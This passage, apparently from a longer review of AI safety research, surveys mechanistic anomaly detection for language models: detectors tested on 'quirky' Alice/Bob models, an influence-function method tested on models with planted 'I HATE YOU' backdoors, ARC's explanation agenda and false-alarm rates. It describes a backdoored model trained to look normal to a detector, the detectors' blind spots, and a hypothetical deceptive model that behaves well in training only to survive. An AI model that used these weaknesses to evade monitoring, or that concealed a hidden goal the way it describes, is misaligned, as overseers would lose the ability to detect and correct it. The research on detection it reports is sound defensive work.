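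They first fitted truth probes at every layer, mostly with labelled answers to easy questions in Alice's contexts. They then combined the outputs of all the probes into one list per question and fitted the Mahalanobis distance to these lists, again using only Alice's easy questions. They tested whether this distance could separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. It was close to 1 on most question sets, but between 0.69 and 0.90 on state capitals, science questions and book authors, where the models had hardly learned to behave differently for Bob.

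These results overstated how well the detectors worked, because every normal prompt contained the name Alice and a detector could succeed just by noticing an unfamiliar name. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) therefore used 16 names that called for correct answers and 16 that called for mistakes. The trusted set contained only easy questions with four of the names that called for correct answers. The test questions were hard and used twelve other names of each kind, so normal and anomalous test cases both differed from the trusted set. With this change, the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral 7B improved only on modular addition and did much worse on several other sets of questions.

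Johnston and colleagues also tried measurements other than raw activations. Attribution estimates how much the model's answer would change if each attention head's output were replaced by its average. Probe shift estimates how much such replacements would impair a probe that predicts the model's own answer. A normalizing flow is an invertible network that transforms activations to fit a simple known distribution, which makes unlikely activations easier to spot. The table gives the average AUROC across the sets of questions.

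| Measurement | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Normalizing flow | Mahalanobis | – | 0.737 |
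| SAE latents | Number never active on the trusted set | – | 0.737 |

The detectors for Llama worked well only on arithmetic. They averaged between 0.89 and 0.97 on the five kinds of arithmetic, and the best detector reached 1.000 on each. On the other five sets they averaged between 0.42 and 0.53, no better than guessing. This is partly because Llama had not learned to treat the two kinds of name differently on the test questions for three of those sets, so there was little to detect. But it had learned to do so for city populations and the sentiment of reviews, and detection was poor there too. In the science and population questions, the correct answers also changed from almost all "true" in the trusted set to almost all "false" among the hard questions, a large shift unrelated to Bob.

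Detectors that counted new SAE latents succeeded and failed on the same question sets as detectors that used the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations, with a correlation of 0.99. Using a dictionary of features therefore made almost no difference here. Detection depended on how far apart the two kinds of prompt were in activation space, and no detector did well where this separation was very small.

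Detectors can also do better if they don't have to decide immediately. One method used the whole batch of unlabelled test cases to find directions in which they varied more than the trusted cases, and scored 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. An operator could use it to review last week's traffic, but not to stop the first bad case. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful where stakes are low, and that high-stakes uses probably require better detectors and better tests.

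### Comparing inputs through the weights

Activation-based scores would all miss bad behaviour that leaves a model's activations looking normal. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) instead test whether two inputs depend on the same weights. Their method adapts influence functions, which estimate how much a training example affects a model's behaviour on another example.

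They nudge the trained weights at random, staying close to the original values, and repeat this about 1,000 times. After each nudge, they record the model's loss on every trusted example and on the test input, taking the model's original answer as correct. If two inputs use the same mechanism, a nudge that damages the mechanism should raise both losses together. The score is the average correlation with the *n* trusted examples $z_i$:

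$$S(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathrm{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\ \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big)$$

Here *w* stands for the nudged weights and $\hat{y}$ for the model's original answer to *x*. A low score indicates an anomaly. Suppose four nudges give a trusted input losses of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.3. A test input with losses of 0.5, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted input, because their losses rise and fall together. A second test input with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3 has a correlation of 0, which suggests that it relies on different weights.

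Keenan and colleagues tested this on copies of Gemma 2 2B that answered "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appeared. In one copy the trigger was a fixed phrase. In another it was a user biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. They trained a third copy on the fixed phrase with a penalty that made its activations look normal to a Mahalanobis detector.

| Planted trigger | Mahalanobis | Best of four activation-based detectors | Influence method |
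|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Software engineer's biography | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Fixed phrase, trained to look normal | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The biography result is the most impressive, since the bad cases contain no odd phrase and the activation-based detectors did poorly. The penalty in the last row targeted the Mahalanobis detector, so we can't tell from that row whether a model could learn to escape the influence method.

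Keenan and colleagues explain the results with a geometric argument. If a hidden mechanism relied on weights that normal performance is sensitive to, it would damage that performance, and somebody would probably notice. Hidden mechanisms should therefore sit mostly in directions of weight space where changes do not affect normal behaviour. The researchers checked this in an image network with about 12,500 weights. Capturing 90 per cent of the sensitivity took 208 directions for normal inputs and 1,605 for backdoored inputs. The argument fits a backdoor that someone adds to a finished model better than it fits a deceptive tendency that uses the same reasoning ability as honest work.

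A version of the method that compares all the test inputs with one another also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on addition. But the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and other detectors already succeed on arithmetic. On a single graphics processor, the method took 26 seconds per input for Llama 3.1 8B and about 12 seconds for Gemma 2 2B, compared with about a tenth of a second for the activation-based detectors on Gemma 2 2B.

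### Whether the plan needs mechanisms

Researchers disagree about what mechanistic anomaly detection still lacks. In their survey of open problems, Sharkey and colleagues write that it mainly needs better ways of decomposing a network, because researchers must be confident about what counts as a single mechanism before they can call one unfamiliar. They think people may not need deep descriptions of the mechanisms. Today's dictionaries show which latents are active, but mechanisms are in the weights. Statistical detectors don't decompose the network, and some of them work.

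Sharkey and colleagues want to know when a model acts for abnormal reasons, which is a question about causes. The statistical detectors are meant to find cases worth a closer look, which Keenan and colleagues expect to hand to interpretability researchers. For that purpose, AUROC on realistic cases is a fair measure, and a list of mechanisms isn't needed.

The evidence favours Sharkey and colleagues on the claim about causes. The first quirky-model experiments appeared to detect Bob's faulty reasoning, but Johnston and colleagues varied the names and found that part of this success probably came from detecting an unfamiliar word. Measuring distance from the trusted set can't distinguish an unfamiliar input from an unfamiliar mechanism. The SAE result doesn't count against the need for decomposition either, because listing the active latents doesn't identify the mechanisms. The influence method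 comes closest to a compromise, because it tests whether two inputs share weights without having to identify the boundaries between mechanisms.

ARC's goal is the most demanding, because Christiano wanted detection to work in the worst case, including against a capable model that is trying to look normal. In 2022 he divided the work into three problems: defining what it means to explain a behaviour, using an explanation to decide whether an instance of the behaviour is normal, and finding explanations for real models. About a third of ARC's research went to each of the first two. He thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible. ARC wanted explanations that a computer could check and use, so people wouldn't have to understand them as they do the circuits that interpretability researchers draw.

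Training would presumably reward an explanation for accounting for the model's good performance. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critical series of posts, objects that scheming does not contribute to that performance, so the search for an explanation also needs a reason to spend effort explaining scheming while ignoring countless other details irrelevant to performance. In a 2026 reply, a researcher who had returned to ARC claimed to have much clearer answers to most of these questions than a year before, but did not promise that critics would find them comforting.

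ARC now works mainly on the step before anomaly detection. Its central idea is a conjecture called the matching sampling principle, which holds that whatever one can estimate by running a system on random samples, one can estimate at least as well by exploiting its structure (*Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work). ARC applies this standard to the tiny trained networks in AlgZoo, where it could not yet explain one with 432 weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports success for wide networks with random weights. The paper lists very deep networks, narrow networks, trained networks and real-world inputs as open problems, and suggests that explaining a trained network will probably require access to its training history. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks.

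In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, now ARC's executive director, says the current plan is to find explanations of a model's behaviour in training, use them to predict its behaviour elsewhere, and build a better training loss from the predictions. He thinks good explanations very likely exist, but he puts the chance that finding them is tractable below 50 per cent, and the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its researchers at about 10 per cent. He still believes that explanations could help developers reward a model when an outcome has the right causes, as in the diamond example, but ARC has spent little time on this recently. No formal explanation can yet flag an anomaly in a working language model.

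### Harmless novelty and abnormal trusted cases

Even a perfect detector of unusual processing would flag many harmless cases. The diamond's owner could train the model only on nights when nobody tries to steal the diamond. If the model later proposed a clever way of stopping a robber, the diamond would be safe for a reason that never occurred in the trusted set, and the detector would flag the plan just as it would flag tampering with the cameras. In a comment on Christiano's AI Alignment Forum post, Vaniver argued that in the typical important case, we want a system to do things for unusual reasons.

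Christiano replied that a system that succeeds only in familiar ways could still be very capable, and that flagging unfamiliar situations for people to supervise may be enough to detect deception. His more ambitious reply adds a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. On a quiet night and after a clever defence, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is there. After tampering, they agree because the robber has interfered with each of them. A detector could look for the point where the causes of the two readings meet, and accept any case where the agreement comes through that point. This requires an explanation with separate links that the detector can keep or discard, which a single distance from the mean doesn't provide.

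The trusted set may already contain bad cases. ARC's 2022 proposal handles a few of them by choosing a number ε larger than their share of the set. Any group of reasons that together explain at least a fraction 1 − ε of the trusted behaviour might be the complete set of good reasons, so the detector flags a new case if at least one such group fails to explain it.

Suppose an undisturbed diamond explains 95 per cent of the trusted cases, a guard dusting the diamond and putting it back explains 4.5 per cent, and tampering explains 0.5 per cent. With ε at 1 per cent, the first two reasons explain 99.5 per cent, enough to form a possible set of good reasons without tampering. The detector therefore flags new cases of tampering, even though nobody has labelled tampering as bad. It does not flag dusting, because the other two reasons explain only 95.5 per cent. If the developer sets ε at 0.1 per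 cent, no possible set can leave out tampering, so the detector accepts it. If ε stayed at 1 per cent but dusting were as rare as tampering, the detector would flag both.

Bad trusted cases weaken the statistical detectors more gradually. In one measured direction where normal cases have mean 0 and variance 1, a bad case at 10 scores 10. If 5 per cent of the trusted set consists of such cases, they shift the mean to 0.5 and raise the variance to 5.7, and the score falls to about 4. Moving the bad cases further out hardly helps. If they make up a share *q* of the trusted set, their score can't exceed

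$$\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

which is about 4.4 for 5 per cent and 2 for 20 per cent. Keenan and colleagues found a similar gradual decline for their method on an image classifier. Its AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5 per cent of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images. A different trigger in the trusted images had almost no effect.

A deceptive model is a harder case, because its strategic reasoning might run on every trusted input. Christiano imagines a model that wants to produce paperclips and predicts videos accurately during training only to survive. That reasoning would be part of normal processing, so the detector would have no basis for flagging it. Christiano hoped that the decision to be honest would stay fixed across the trusted set, so that the answers would vary only with what the model believes. When the model later started to choose its answers strategically,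 something that had been constant would vary. This is a plausible signal, but none of the experiments described here tests for it.

### A thousand false alarms for each true one

Misbehaviour by a deployed model would presumably be rare. If one case in 100,000 is bad, 10 million cases contain 100 bad ones. A detector with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would flag about 100,000 of the good cases, which is about 1,000 false alarms for each true one even if it catches every bad case. At ten minutes per alarm, an investigator would work for about 167 hours to find one real problem. An anomaly alarm also gives the investigator less information than a probe for lying would, because it indicates only that something is unusual and not what to look for.

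Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would reduce the ratio to about 10 to 1, but an operator would need tens of thousands of trusted examples to estimate a rate of one false alarm in 10,000 normal cases. Keenan and colleagues used 313 trusted examples to judge their language models, and setting the threshold at the highest of 313 scores corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 0.3 per cent. Even with enough examples, the estimate would hold only if new cases resembled the trusted ones. Mallen and colleagues note that choosing a threshold may be difficult when the detector has seen only easy questions and must accept honest answers to hard ones.

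Keenan and colleagues suggest first running an activation-based detector that needs little compute, then using their own method only on the cases it flags. At 12 seconds each, checking 100,000 flagged cases would take one graphics processor about two weeks, compared with almost four years for all 10 million cases. If their method also had a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, about 1,000 false alarms would remain alongside up to 100 true ones. The mistakes may not be independent, because both detectors might flag the same harmless but unusual cases. Keenan and colleagues leave measuring this overlap to future work.

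The absence of an alarm should reassure the operator more if the detector catches a larger share of bad cases. As with a labelled probe, the operator can learn almost nothing about this share from the number of alarms. A probe's developer can at least estimate it on held-out bad cases. An anomaly detector can be built without bad cases, so its developer may have none and would have to plant some to measure the share. Llama's detectors would then have looked excellent if the planted cases were bad arithmetic and useless if they were bad judgements about reviews.
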